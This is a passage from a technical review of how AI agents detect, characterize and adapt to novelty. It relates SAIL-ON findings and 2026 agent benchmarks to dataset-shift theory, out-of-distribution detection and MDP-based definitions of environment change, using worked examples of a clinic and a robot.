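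An agent can still use detection to decide when to spend effort on exploring or when to call a person. Holder and colleagues conclude that agents have to divide limited resources between detecting novelty and accommodating it.

How much detection matters probably also depends on the domain. Holder and colleagues call interactive domains, such as games, fundamentally different from perceptual ones, such as image recognition. In a game, the agent receives feedback as it acts and can seek more. A drop in its score can prompt it to adapt even if it never detects the novelty. An image classifier can't gather more information by acting. It has to request labels, and it needs some form of detection to choose which images to ask about. In open-set recognition, detection is also part of the task itself, since labeling a raccoon "dog" counts as an error.

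Scheirer gives each kind of domain its own sequence of steps for handling novelty. In perceptual domains, the system extracts features, detects novelty, clusters the novel inputs and learns incrementally. In interactive domains, it senses, detects novelty, characterizes it and revises its plan. Both sequences still put detection before any learning, an order that suits image classifiers better than game-playing agents.

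The finding about characterization conflicts more directly with Liu and colleagues, who think an agent needs characterization to know how to adapt. Scheirer also considers it necessary for separating out nuisance novelty, and writes that detection is not inherently useful. An agent that detects every novelty without characterizing it has no basis for treating a change in the strength of its push differently from a new horizontal force.

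One possible explanation is that SAIL-ON tested the wrong descriptions. In the final phase, agents had to describe novelties using a hierarchy of eight types that applied to every domain. In chess, for example, extra columns on the board are a new object, rooks and bishops that swap starting squares are a new relation, and captured pieces that return after a delay are a new event. These labels help evaluators compare novelties across domains, but they are much less useful to a chess player, because knowing that the novelty is a "relation" does not help the player choose a move.

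A description reduces regret only if it changes the response. Suppose three unfamiliar animals come to the cat flap: a fox with a height of 40, the neighbors' spaniel at 42 and the household's new kitten at 12. The software returns "unknown" for all three and keeps the flap locked. Telling the fox from the spaniel would not help, since both should stay out, but telling animals smaller than the cat from larger ones would let the kitten in. The advantage of working backward from the responses, as Liu and colleagues propose, is that it selects distinctions that change the response, which a universal hierarchy does not do.

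This explanation is untested. None of SAIL-ON's eight metrics measures characterization, and Pinto and colleagues leave such metrics to future work. The finding is therefore evidence against characterization as SAIL-ON's teams practiced it, but only weak evidence against more useful descriptions.

Both findings do count against a fixed sequence of detection, characterization and accommodation. A robust agent needs none of these stages, and one that constantly re-estimates its model needs only accommodation. The default response of Liu and colleagues also lets an agent respond without characterizing the novelty. They describe characterization and response as a loop, in which the agent acts on a rough description, receives feedback and revises its plan. The agent with the axe has to work this way too.

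### Agents in 2026

SAIL-ON's lessons come from agents that teams built between 2019 and 2023. Agents based on large language models have since become very good at learning unfamiliar environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the agent must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. The paper called it the only unsaturated benchmark of general agentic intelligence as of March 2026. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

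Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the software around the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. In the second setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels.

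Astra's notes look much like characterization. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it played a maze game with guards, starting with a program for navigation, adding others for combat and for moving patrols, and checking its predictions against what it observed. These descriptions were specific enough to act on, unlike "object" or "relation". But ARC Prize did not test the model without these descriptions, so they are only suggestive evidence that characterization helps.

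An unfamiliar game is also an easier problem than an unannounced change. A player of a new game knows from the start that it has to learn the rules, so it has no change to detect and no old strategy to give up. ARC Prize adds that the games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics. In a SAIL-ON trial, by contrast, the agent already has a working strategy, and nobody tells it when that strategy stops working.

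Current agents do less well on that problem. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents perform by typing commands in a terminal. They identified an assumption behind a successful solution, such as where a resource is or how a tool behaves, and changed the environment so that the assumption no longer held. They kept the goal the same and checked that each task could still be solved. The agents did substantially worse on the changed tasks.

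*AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests agents in environments whose hidden rules may change without notice. The agents' descriptions of the rules and rule changes were often partly correct but incomplete. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses text games with odd hidden rules, such as one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layouts change between episodes while the rules stay fixed, which can slow the agents' learning. The best human players scored higher than the best agent and recovered from setbacks more often.

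The records of the terminal tasks are relevant to the dispute about characterization. Singh and colleagues found that agents often saw evidence of the change but failed to diagnose its cause and revise their strategy. An agent might get an error from a tool that now works differently and keep retrying the same command. In the framework's terms, the change is often an observation novelty, so better sensors would not help. The agents seem to fail at characterization, the stage that made no significant difference in SAIL-ON. An experimenter could test this by telling some agents the cause of the change and comparing their success with that of the others.

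## Novelty theories and dataset shift

Statisticians were classifying unannounced changes well before 2020. They use the terms dataset shift and distribution shift when the data a model receives in use follow a different distribution from its training data, and they name each kind of shift after the part of the distribution that changes. Novelty theorists and statisticians often describe the same event, such as a tool that starts to behave differently, so it is reasonable to ask whether they need two theories.

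### Which factor changes

Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ its label. Their joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses these factors to define three shifts:

- In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same.
- In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same.
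- In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes and $P(X)$ stays the same.

A fourth kind, semantic shift, occurs when inputs come from classes absent from training. Open-set recognition deals with this shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way.

A clinic can illustrate all four. Its software diagnoses each patient with flu or a cold from a single input, whether the patient has a fever. Of 100 patients in the training data, 40 have flu, all with a fever, and 60 have colds, 10 of them with a fever. The software therefore diagnoses flu whenever there is a fever. Then one of these things happens:

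- The clinic asks many people without a fever to stay at home, so the share of patients with a fever rises from 50 to 80 percent (covariate shift).
- Spring comes, and the share of patients with flu falls from 40 to 10 percent (label shift).
- The health authority narrows its definition of flu, so that half of the former flu cases now count as colds (concept shift).
- A new disease that always causes a fever accounts for 20 percent of patients, and flu and colds keep their old proportions among the rest (semantic shift).

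The table gives the numbers per 100 patients. The last column is the fewest errors that any rule based only on fever could make.

| | Flu, fever | Cold, fever | Cold, no fever | New disease, fever | Software's errors | Fewest possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Covariate shift | 64 | 16 | 20 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Label shift | 10 | 15 | 75 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
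| Concept shift | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Semantic shift | 32 | 8 | 40 | 20 | 28 | 28 |

Label shift changes $P(Y \mid X)$, as concept shift does. In spring, the chance that a patient with a fever has flu falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the same drop as under the new definition of flu. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines concept shift as any change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so the change in spring would also count as concept shift. The two are distinct only if concept shift also requires $P(X)$ to stay the same.

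Other papers define the terms in conflicting ways. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in $P(Y)$ with $P(Y \mid X)$ fixed. Under that definition, $P(Y)$ can change only if $P(X)$ does, so every label shift would be a covariate shift. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes semantic shift as a difference in $P(Y)$, which would include an ordinary spring change in how often known classes appear.

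### The four shifts in the framework

How these shifts map to the framework depends on what counts as a world state. The obvious choice is one patient, described by disease and temperature. Patients who differ in either have a dissimilarity of 1. The record then contains flu with a fever and colds with and without one. Under the first three shifts, every patient matches an earlier one, so no patient is novel. A patient with the new disease is a world novelty, but an imperceptible one, because the software has processed fevers before.

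The other choice is to include the distribution in the world state, as with the gray cat's visits per night. Boult and colleagues add that world novelty can then cause problems of domain adaptation, the field that adjusts models to shifted data. For the clinic, a world state would be a whole row of the table. Let the world dissimilarity of two rows be the share of patients who would have to change columns to turn one row into the other, and let the observation dissimilarity be the difference in the share with a fever. The dissimilarities from the training row are:

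| | World | Observation | Regret per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Label shift | 0.30 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Concept shift | 0.20 | 0 | 10 |
| Semantic shift | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

With both thresholds at 0.05, all four shifts are world novelties, and all except the concept shift are also observation novelties. The concept shift changes the definition of flu, which the clinic could miss if it only measured temperatures.

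The last column shows observation regret, the software's errors minus the fewest possible. The covariate shift and the label shift are equally large in the world, but only the label shift gives a reason to change the software. After the covariate shift, the software makes more errors than before, but no other rule based on fever would make fewer. A statistician could easily compute observation regret, but none of the four definitions of shift includes it.

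The mapping fails in two kinds of case. First, suppose that one patient in 1,000 has always had a particular disease. A training set of 100 patients has about a 90 percent chance of including nobody with it. The first patient with the disease to arrive afterwards is then a world novelty if each patient is a world state, even though no distribution has changed. If a world state is a whole row, this patient changes it by only 0.01, which is below the threshold. A designer who wants to detect both the rare disease and the spring has to keep two kinds of record.

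The new definition of flu is harder to fit into the framework. In the table, the official diagnosis is part of the world, but the patients and their viruses have not changed. If the world state lists viruses instead, both dissimilarities are 0 even though the software's errors triple. The new definition changes the task, and no type of novelty in the framework covers that.

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) mentions other concept shifts, which occur because an important unobserved feature has changed. If a cold virus that causes fevers displaced half of the flu cases, the clinic's numbers would be the same as under the new definition. Here the world has changed, not just the definition, and "imperceptible novelty" is a good description. The shift taxonomy still calls both cases concept shift.

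### What the shift assumptions make possible

Each definition of shift also specifies what stays the same, which a statistician can test and then use. In spring, for example, the clinic could send samples from a few dozen patients to a laboratory and check that all the flu patients and about one in six of the cold patients have a fever. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the most common mistake is to name the shift without checking whether the stable part is believable.

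If $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable, the clinic can correct for covariate shift by importance weighting, which multiplies each training example by

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

The weight is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a patient with a fever and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for one without. All 10 training errors are on patients with a fever, so the clinic correctly predicts 10 × 1.6 = 16 errors without any new diagnoses.

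Label shift allows a similar trick. In spring, 25 percent of patients have a fever. If $q$ is the unknown share with flu, then

$$q + \tfrac{1}{6}(1-q) = 0.25$$

which gives $q = 0.1$. The clinic then weights each training flu case by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and each cold by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The training patients with a fever now count as 10 flu cases and 15 colds, so the software should switch to diagnosing a cold.

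Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) point out in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* that this method fails when a new class appears. With the new disease, 60 percent of patients have a fever, and the same equation gives $q = 0.52$, but the true share of flu is 0.32. The method has counted every case of the new disease as flu.

Garg and colleagues prove that this problem can be solved only if the new class never produces some inputs, and those inputs are enough to work out the shares of the known classes. At the clinic, the only patients who certainly don't have the new disease are those without a fever. From them, the clinic can work out that 48 percent of all patients have colds. But none of them has flu, so the other 52 percent could be any mixture of flu and the new disease. If the new disease always took away the sense of smell, and flu and colds never did, the clinic could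 estimate all three shares.

The problem gets harder when the known classes may also change in other ways. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, prove that one of Garg and colleagues' sufficient conditions is then no longer enough. For any algorithm, there are cases that meet the condition, and that some classifier solves perfectly, in which the algorithm does no better than chance. Their own method has two requirements. A model must be able to separate the new class perfectly from the known ones, which rules out the raccoon that looks just like a dog, and the known classes must never produce inputs outside the range of the training data.

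Shift theory also supplies error bounds. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, restate an existing one for two-class problems:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + d(P_S, P_T) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|\big\}$$

Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of the model $h$ before and after the shift, and $d$ measures how far the distribution of inputs has moved. The functions $f_S$ and $f_T$ give the correct label for each input before and after the shift. At the clinic, this label can be the probability of flu. The last term is the average difference between the two functions, taken over the old inputs or the new ones, whichever gives the smaller average. Under the new definition of flu, the inputs have not moved, and the probability of flu falls by 0.4 for the half of patients with a fever. The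 bound is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3, which equals the new error rate.

Chen and Xia show that concept shift is ill-defined when some inputs never occurred in training. Suppose the software received exact temperatures and no training patient had been above 40°C. The training distribution then implies nothing about the chance of flu at 42°C, so $f_S$ can take any value there. Chen and Xia therefore match the new inputs with old ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, and compare the labels within each pair. The patient at 42°C might be matched with one at 40°C. The resulting bound requires that the model's output and the loss change only gradually with their inputs.

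Shift theory has therefore had to use the idea behind open-set recognition, distance from the training data, to handle unfamiliar inputs. In the talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) asked for something similar, "distribution-independent" machine learning, with guarantees such as a limit on how sharply a model's output can change. The framework of Boult and colleagues can classify the patient at 42°C as novel, but it provides no method for adjusting the software.

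### Is novelty only shift under another name?

Someone who prefers the older theory could argue as follows:

1. An agent's experience is a sample from some distribution, and so is whatever it encounters later.
2. Something is novel if the earlier distribution gave it no probability, or almost none.
3. If it then occurs, the later distribution must differ from the earlier one, which is a shift.
4. Shift theory can describe any such difference, including differences in hidden state and in the effects of actions.

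Novelty would then be a kind of shift and would not need its own theory. Chaudhari and colleagues come close to the third premise when they write that the emergence of a new class is in itself a shift. They model the new data as a mixture, $(1-\alpha)P_{\text{known}} + \alpha P_{\text{new}}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the new class (0.2 in the example of the new disease). They do not conclude that theories of novelty are redundant.

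The fourth premise used to be the weak one, because the classic definitions cover only inputs and labels. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) largely fixes this weakness. It splits one step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five parts, each of which can shift: the starting state, the observation mechanism, the way the policy runs, the transition dynamics and the reward. The cat flap's new sensor, which measures in inches, is a shift in the observation mechanism, and the horizontal force in CartPole is a shift in the dynamics.

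Their taxonomy also covers some changes that the framework does not. If the clinic's software earns a reward for each correct diagnosis, the new definition of flu is a shift in the reward. Running an agent at lower numerical precision is a shift in how the policy runs, but it changes neither the world nor the observations. Wibowo and colleagues leave to future research how to work out from the data which part has shifted.

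The first premise is harder to assess. One can always assume that a distribution exists, but no amount of data will identify it for an event that happens once. An agent also influences what it encounters, so its data change as it learns. Wibowo and colleagues deal with this by defining shift as a change in the rule that generates the data. If obstacles in a grid always move one cell per step, there is no shift, even though their positions keep changing. A shift occurs if they start to move two cells per step.

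The framework permits either view. If world states are positions, a new arrangement of obstacles can be novel even when the rule is the same. But Boult and colleagues' novelty measure for CartPole is zero whenever the rule is the same, so in that example it measures shift.

The argument fails at its second premise. In the framework, novelty depends on what has happened so far, whereas the premise defines it by what was probable. The rare disease had a probability of 1 in 1,000 before the training data were collected and has the same probability now, so the patient who has it is novel even though the distribution hasn't shifted. Comparing samples instead of distributions would not fix the premise, because two samples of 100 patients almost never match exactly, and nearly every new batch would then count as a shift. *Explanation Shift* (2023) defines "out-of-distribution" as a property of a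 whole dataset, and a single patient can't show that a distribution has changed.

Events like this can matter even if they stay as rare as they always were. If the rare disease kills without prompt treatment, the clinic needs its software to call a doctor for the first patient, long before anyone could estimate a new distribution. A defender could fairly say that such events hardly matter if the only harm is an occasional wrong diagnosis.

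The argument does succeed for novelties that persist. In SAIL-ON's standard trials, the novelty stays until the end, so a statistician could describe each trial as a shift at an unknown time and omit very little. Much of the experimental evidence about novelty is therefore also evidence about shift.

### Rival names for detection

Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs have yet another set of terms. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare four fields:

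| Field | Training data | Unfamiliar inputs in a typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Unlabeled, possibly with some anomalies | Rare items that deviate from the rest |
| Novelty detection | Clean examples of one normal class | Other classes from the same dataset |
| Open-set recognition | Labeled examples of several classes | Other classes from the same dataset |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Labeled examples of several classes | A different dataset |

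Salehi and colleagues report that researchers use the names interchangeably, but that the fields have developed separately and researchers in each have missed ideas from the others. The last two rows differ mainly in the test. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues add that some out-of-distribution methods train on unfamiliar data, which conflicts with the assumptions of open-set recognition.

The choice of test can make a large difference. An image from another dataset may show a new class, but it may also differ in resolution or style, and a detector can learn to recognize the source. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this with detectors trained partly on unfamiliar images. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50 percent.

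For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, a simple linear detector scored 94.5 percent when its training included other images from the test's unfamiliar dataset. It scored 74.7 percent when it had trained only on other unfamiliar datasets. A formula that used no unfamiliar images scored 80.8 percent, so the training had made the detector worse at recognizing anything new. On the larger ImageNet collection, about a quarter of the apparent gain over the formula remained when the test's dataset was left out of training. Lee and Kang found no such problem when researchers used a designated validation dataset to set just one constant.

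Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that the usual methods look for unusual features or uncertain predictions, which does not establish whether an input comes from a different distribution. However, their own terms overlap. They classify inputs from unseen classes as semantic shift, but they also say that an anomaly can be a rare draw from the training distribution, with no shift, and the patient with the rare disease fits both descriptions.

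In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticize defining "out-of-distribution" as a difference in distribution and distinguish four meanings of the term. They warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on out-of-distribution data in general. Wibowo and colleagues similarly criticize claims that an agent is "robust to distributional shift". None of the studies they selected tested a change in the observation mechanism.

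Recent papers that try to unify the fields differ on which one contains the others. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) treats out-of-distribution detection as a foundation for systems that find and learn new objects. *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) surveys open-set methods for text as responses to a kind of shift.

Even if researchers agreed on names, they would still have to decide what counts as a new class. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) gives examples from a standard test where a detector wrongly accepts a hot air balloon as a "balloon" and a cruise liner as an "ocean liner". The paper concludes that "out-of-distribution" can become ill-defined when the known classes are broad and the new labels are narrow. As with the dog breeds, the framework leaves this decision to the world dissimilarity function, so an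 evaluator at least has to specify whether a hot air balloon counts as a balloon before scoring the detector.

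## Novelty as a change to a Markov decision process

Researchers who build test environments for game-playing agents often define novelty as the difference between an environment before and after a change. They specify both versions of the environment and don't use a record of experience. Many describe both versions as Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step.

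### What can change

An MDP is a tuple $(S, A, T, r, \mu)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward for doing so is $r(s, a)$, and $\mu(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward on average.

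In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation $o$, drawn with probability $Z(o \mid s)$, rather than the state $s$ itself, so $Z$ serves as the perceptual operator.

The word "state" has a narrower meaning in an MDP than in the framework. In CartPole, the state of the MDP is the position and motion of the cart and pole, and gravity is part of $T$. Changing gravity therefore gives a new MDP with the same set of states, but in the framework it gives a new world state.

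Suppose a robot in a grid of cells has to pick up a yellow key, open a door with it and reach a goal in the next room. The table lists changes to one part of this task at a time. We assume that the world state includes the rules, and that an observation is novel if the old rules could not have produced it.

| Part | Change | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| States | A chest appears, the first in this world | World and observation novelty |
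| Actions | The robot can now jump over a cell | World novelty, imperceptible until the robot jumps |
| Transitions | The blue key opens the door and the yellow key does not | World novelty, imperceptible until the robot tries a key |
| Rewards | The goal pays only if the robot arrives with a ball | None, because the task has changed and the world has not |
| Observations | The camera shows every key as gray | Faux novelty, or world novelty if the world dissimilarity counts the camera |
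| Starting distribution | Every episode starts in the far room | None if the robot has been there before, unless the world state includes the distribution |

Agent novelty is missing from the last column because it depends on the robot's software.

### Changes that look alike

An agent that notices a change may still not know which part of the process changed. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of ten cells with a wall at the far end. It starts in cell 1 and moves forward one cell at a time, and after each move a sensor reports the number of its cell. One day the first reading is 3 instead of 2. The table shows three possible causes, with the readings each would produce:

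| What changed | After 1 move | After 2 moves | After 9 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Transitions: each move covers two cells | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Observations: the sensor reads 1 too high | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Starting distribution: the robot starts in cell 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

After one move, all three causes fit the readings. A second move distinguishes the faster robot from the other two causes. The faulty sensor and the new starting cell give the same readings until the robot reaches the wall, where only the faulty sensor can report 11. If the robot's task never takes it to the wall, its readings cannot distinguish these two causes.

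The robot can never tell some changes apart. If the start, the wall and everything else in the corridor moved up by one cell, the readings would always match those of the faulty sensor. This hardly matters, because the same actions work equally well in both cases.

Randomness makes the two causes slower to tell apart. Suppose one move in five leaves the reading unchanged, either because the floor is slippery and the robot stays where it is, or because the sensor repeats its last reading. The two causes give different readings only when a fresh reading follows a repeated one. The reading then rises by 1 if the floor is slippery, and by 2 or more if the sensor sticks. Two moves produce this sequence with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In a longer corridor, ten moves produce it at least once with probability about 0.86.

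The agent may also have learned to avoid the experience that would show whether the environment has changed. In one example from *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), lava at first ends the episode with a reward of −1 and later becomes safe to walk on. The agent can discover this only by stepping on the lava.

One response is to let agents explore before they are scored. *Benchmarking World-model Learning* proposes a test in which an agent first interacts with an environment that gives no rewards. The agent is then scored in a different but related environment, on tasks that can include detecting a change in dynamics. In the corridor, an agent with no reward to pursue would have more reason to inspect the wall.

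### Ways of specifying the change

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses the simplest notation, in which a novelty turns an MDP $M$ into another MDP $M'$. The software replaces $M$ with $M'$ at a chosen episode without telling the agent, and comes with 11 ready-made novelties, including the change from the yellow key to the blue one. The number of actions, the format of the observations and the reward stay the same. Balloch, Lin and colleagues treat everything except the agent's decision-making, even its sensors, as part of the environment, so they regard all their novelties as world novelties.

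They also sort novelties by their effect on the best solution. A barrier novelty makes it longer, as when the door needs two keys, and a shortcut novelty makes it shorter, as when the door no longer needs one. A delta novelty is defined as one that leaves the best solutions the same, but in the example the door needs a different key. Only the length of the best solution stays the same in that case, because a robot that keeps fetching the original yellow key will fail every time.

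NovelGym, the crafting environment of Goel and colleagues, specifies more parts that can change. A function $v: E \to E'$ can change the layout of the grid, the objects and other agents in it, the crafting recipes, the actions, the transitions or the cost of an action, and users can chain several changes together. Goel and colleagues call the result a transformation and reserve the word "novelty" for transformations that are new to a particular agent. For example, a flipped layout is a novelty for an agent that relies on a fixed map, but may not be for one that steers by measured distances to objects.

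Their results show how much the effect of one transformation can vary. When a fence surrounded the trees, the success rate of two agents that combine planning with learning fell by about 0.4, and they recovered in fewer than 70,000 steps. Two agents trained only by reinforcement learning failed completely and needed more than 700,000 steps. When the crafting table caught fire, all four agents failed at first, but one of those trained only by reinforcement learning recovered fastest, in about 127,000 steps, roughly half as many as the agents that also plan.

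Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, in *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, generate changes automatically, to avoid the biases of human designers. For three domains from a planning competition, they estimate that a single change can produce at least 43,000 to 1.6 million new environments. Many of these would be useless as tests, so they want to keep only changes that an agent has a reason and an opportunity to learn about. Let $V_M(\pi)$ be the expected performance of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the original environment. They set three conditions:

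- The change is relevant if $V_M(\pi) \neq V_{M'}(\pi)$ for some policy $\pi$.
- It is noticeable if some policy almost always leads to a sequence of actions and observations in $M'$ that it would almost never produce in $M$.
- It is controllable if $V_{M'}(\pi') > V_{M'}(\pi^*)$ for some policy $\pi'$.

In CartPole, a horizontal force stronger than the agent's push is relevant and noticeable, but not controllable. All three changes in the corridor are noticeable after one move, so noticeability does not guarantee that an agent can identify the change. Controllability closely resembles Boult and colleagues' check for regret in an agent that was optimal in the old world. The published formula for controllability has "at least as good" where the explanation has "better". Under the literal formula, every change would be controllable, because $\pi^*$ is at least as good as itself.

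Their experiment covers only relevance. They made 136 changes to a domain about data networks and planned each problem twice, once with the original model and once with the changed one. They ran both plans in the changed environment and counted the change as relevant if the costs differed for any of ten problems. By their own definitions, this comes closer to testing controllability, since it measures whether knowing about the change alters the outcome.

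*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) presents the most detailed notation, the Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language (T-SAL). It extends a family of languages that planning researchers use to describe actions, their preconditions and their effects. T-SAL divides an environment into a domain, which contains the dynamics, and a scenario generator, which contains the distribution of starting states and the formula for scoring performance. The 30 R-transformations change the domain, for example by adding an action or removing a precondition. T-transformations change the scenario generator. In MDP terms, R-transformations alter $S$, $A$ and $T$, while T-transformations alter $\mu$ and $r$.

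Limiting pushes in CartPole requires both R-transformations and a T-transformation. Three R-transformations add a push budget, allow a push only if the budget is greater than the force, and subtract the force from the budget after each push. A T-transformation then gives every agent a starting budget of 100. With a force of 10, the agent can push nine times. If it cannot observe the budget, it cannot detect the change until the tenth push fails.

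T-SAL makes SAIL-ON's eight informal categories of novelty testable by giving each one a logical formula. Each formula is true or false for a given list of transformations and the environment they change. The formulas are not yet entirely reliable. The push budget is one of the examples of a new action, but it appears to fail that category's formula, which excludes actions the tested agent can perform.

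Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that the category can also depend on how someone wrote the environment down. Molineaux and Dannenhauer's earlier 2021 scheme is less sensitive to this. It classifies a change along several "dimensions" by comparing the original POMDP with the modified one, regardless of the steps between them. But the dimensions are harder to verify and do not match people's intuitive categories.

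T-SAL also cannot describe what an agent observes. Under T-SAL, a robot that loses its GPS signal has undergone no transformation, so in the corridor example T-SAL could express the faster robot and the new starting cell, but not the faulty sensor. The definition by Dannenhauer and colleagues covers the faulty sensor because their environment includes an observation function, although none of their 24 implemented transformations changes that function directly.

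Molineaux and colleagues argue for leaving out the agent's experience because otherwise two agents could face the "same" novelty only if they had had identical experiences, which would make fair comparisons nearly impossible. This is a good reason for an evaluator to specify the change independently of the agents. But the evaluator can't tell from that specification whether the change is new to any of them, and the results with the fence and the fire suggest that the difficulty also depends on the agent.

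### How far the solutions move

Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, try to predict difficulty before any of the tested agents has encountered the change. They define a solution as a sequence of actions that completes the task, and compare the solutions in the old world with those in the new one. For two solutions $p$ and $q$ with $n$ actions each, the distance is

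$$d_n(p, q) = \frac{1}{n\, a_{\max}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert p_i - q_i \rVert$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance between two actions. Let $P_n$ and $Q_n$ be the sets of solutions of length $n$ in the old and new worlds. The difficulty for that length is

$$D_n = \frac{|P_n| - |Q_n| + \sum_{p} \min_{q \in Q_n} d_n(p, q)}{\max(|P_n|, |Q_n|)}$$

The sum includes only as many old solutions as the smaller set contains. The reaction difficulty is the average of $D_n$ over all lengths. The published formulas use one symbol for both the set of solutions and the set of lengths, but the interpretation used here keeps the result between −1 and 1. A novelty is easy if its difficulty is 0 or less, medium if it is above 0 and at most 0.3, and hard if it is above 0.3.

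Suppose a robot takes exactly two actions. It picks one of three keys, yellow, blue or red, and then tries the door. Let the distance between two different actions be 1. In the old world, only the yellow key works.

| Keys that work now | Difficulty | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1 − 1 + 1/2)/1 = 0.5 | Hard |
| Yellow, blue and red | (1 − 3 + 0)/3 ≈ −0.67 | Easy |
| None | (1 − 0 + 0)/1 = 1 | Hard |

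The measure does better than solution length on the change to the blue key, because the old solution no longer works but the best new one is just as long. The last row shows one of the measure's limits. When no key works, the difficulty is at its maximum, but the regret is 0 because the robot can't do anything about it.

The measure also ignores which solution the agent was using. If the yellow and blue keys both used to work and only the blue one still does, the difficulty is 0.5 or 0.75, depending on which old solution the sum includes. The change counts as hard either way, but a robot that always picked the blue key will carry on as before.

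Finding the solutions is harder still. Nikonova and colleagues approximated them with 50 random agents that explored for 100 episodes. That can work in Science Birds, a clone of Angry Birds in which a few lucky shots may clear a level. But the simplified NovelGym task takes 13 steps, and the agent has 28 actions. If only one sequence worked, a random 13-step attempt would succeed less than once in $10^{18}$ tries.

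Nikonova and colleagues tested the predictions on 12 novelties in Science Birds, using agents designed to handle novelty. The agents passed 39.5 percent of games with easy novelties, 38.7 percent with medium ones and 22.1 percent with hard ones, so the measure hardly separated easy from medium. They identify two novelties, one easy and one medium, as misclassified. But two other medium novelties lowered the pass rate by 17 and 19 points, while two of the three hard ones lowered it by 10 and 13.

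Their figures give a correlation of about −0.70 between the predicted difficulty and the change in pass rate. This weakens to about −0.26 without the two extreme cases, a hard novelty that lowered the pass rate by 35 points and an easy one that raised it by 20. The measure may therefore pick out extreme novelties, but there is little evidence that it can rank the ones in between.

### Novelty or a hidden variable

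Some changes only give a new value to a quantity that already existed. CartPole, for example, always had a horizontal force, with a default of 0. If that force becomes 5, one could say either that the world is new or that the agent had never been told about one of the world's variables.

The hidden-parameter MDP from reinforcement learning models the second view. It is a family of MDPs with transitions $T_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$, where the agent does not observe the parameter $\theta$. If $\theta$ can change over time, the process is non-stationary from the agent's point of view. But a designer who knows how $\theta$ changes can include $\theta$ in the state, which gives a stationary POMDP in which the agent only has to infer the value of $\theta$.

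Let $\theta$ be the color of the key that opens the door. Suppose the right key jams on 5 percent of attempts, and there is a 1 percent chance that the color has changed since the last episode, when yellow worked. If the yellow key now fails once, the probability that the color has changed is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.17$$

After a second failure it is 0.80, and after a third 0.99. The agent then tries another key, having adapted by ordinary inference.

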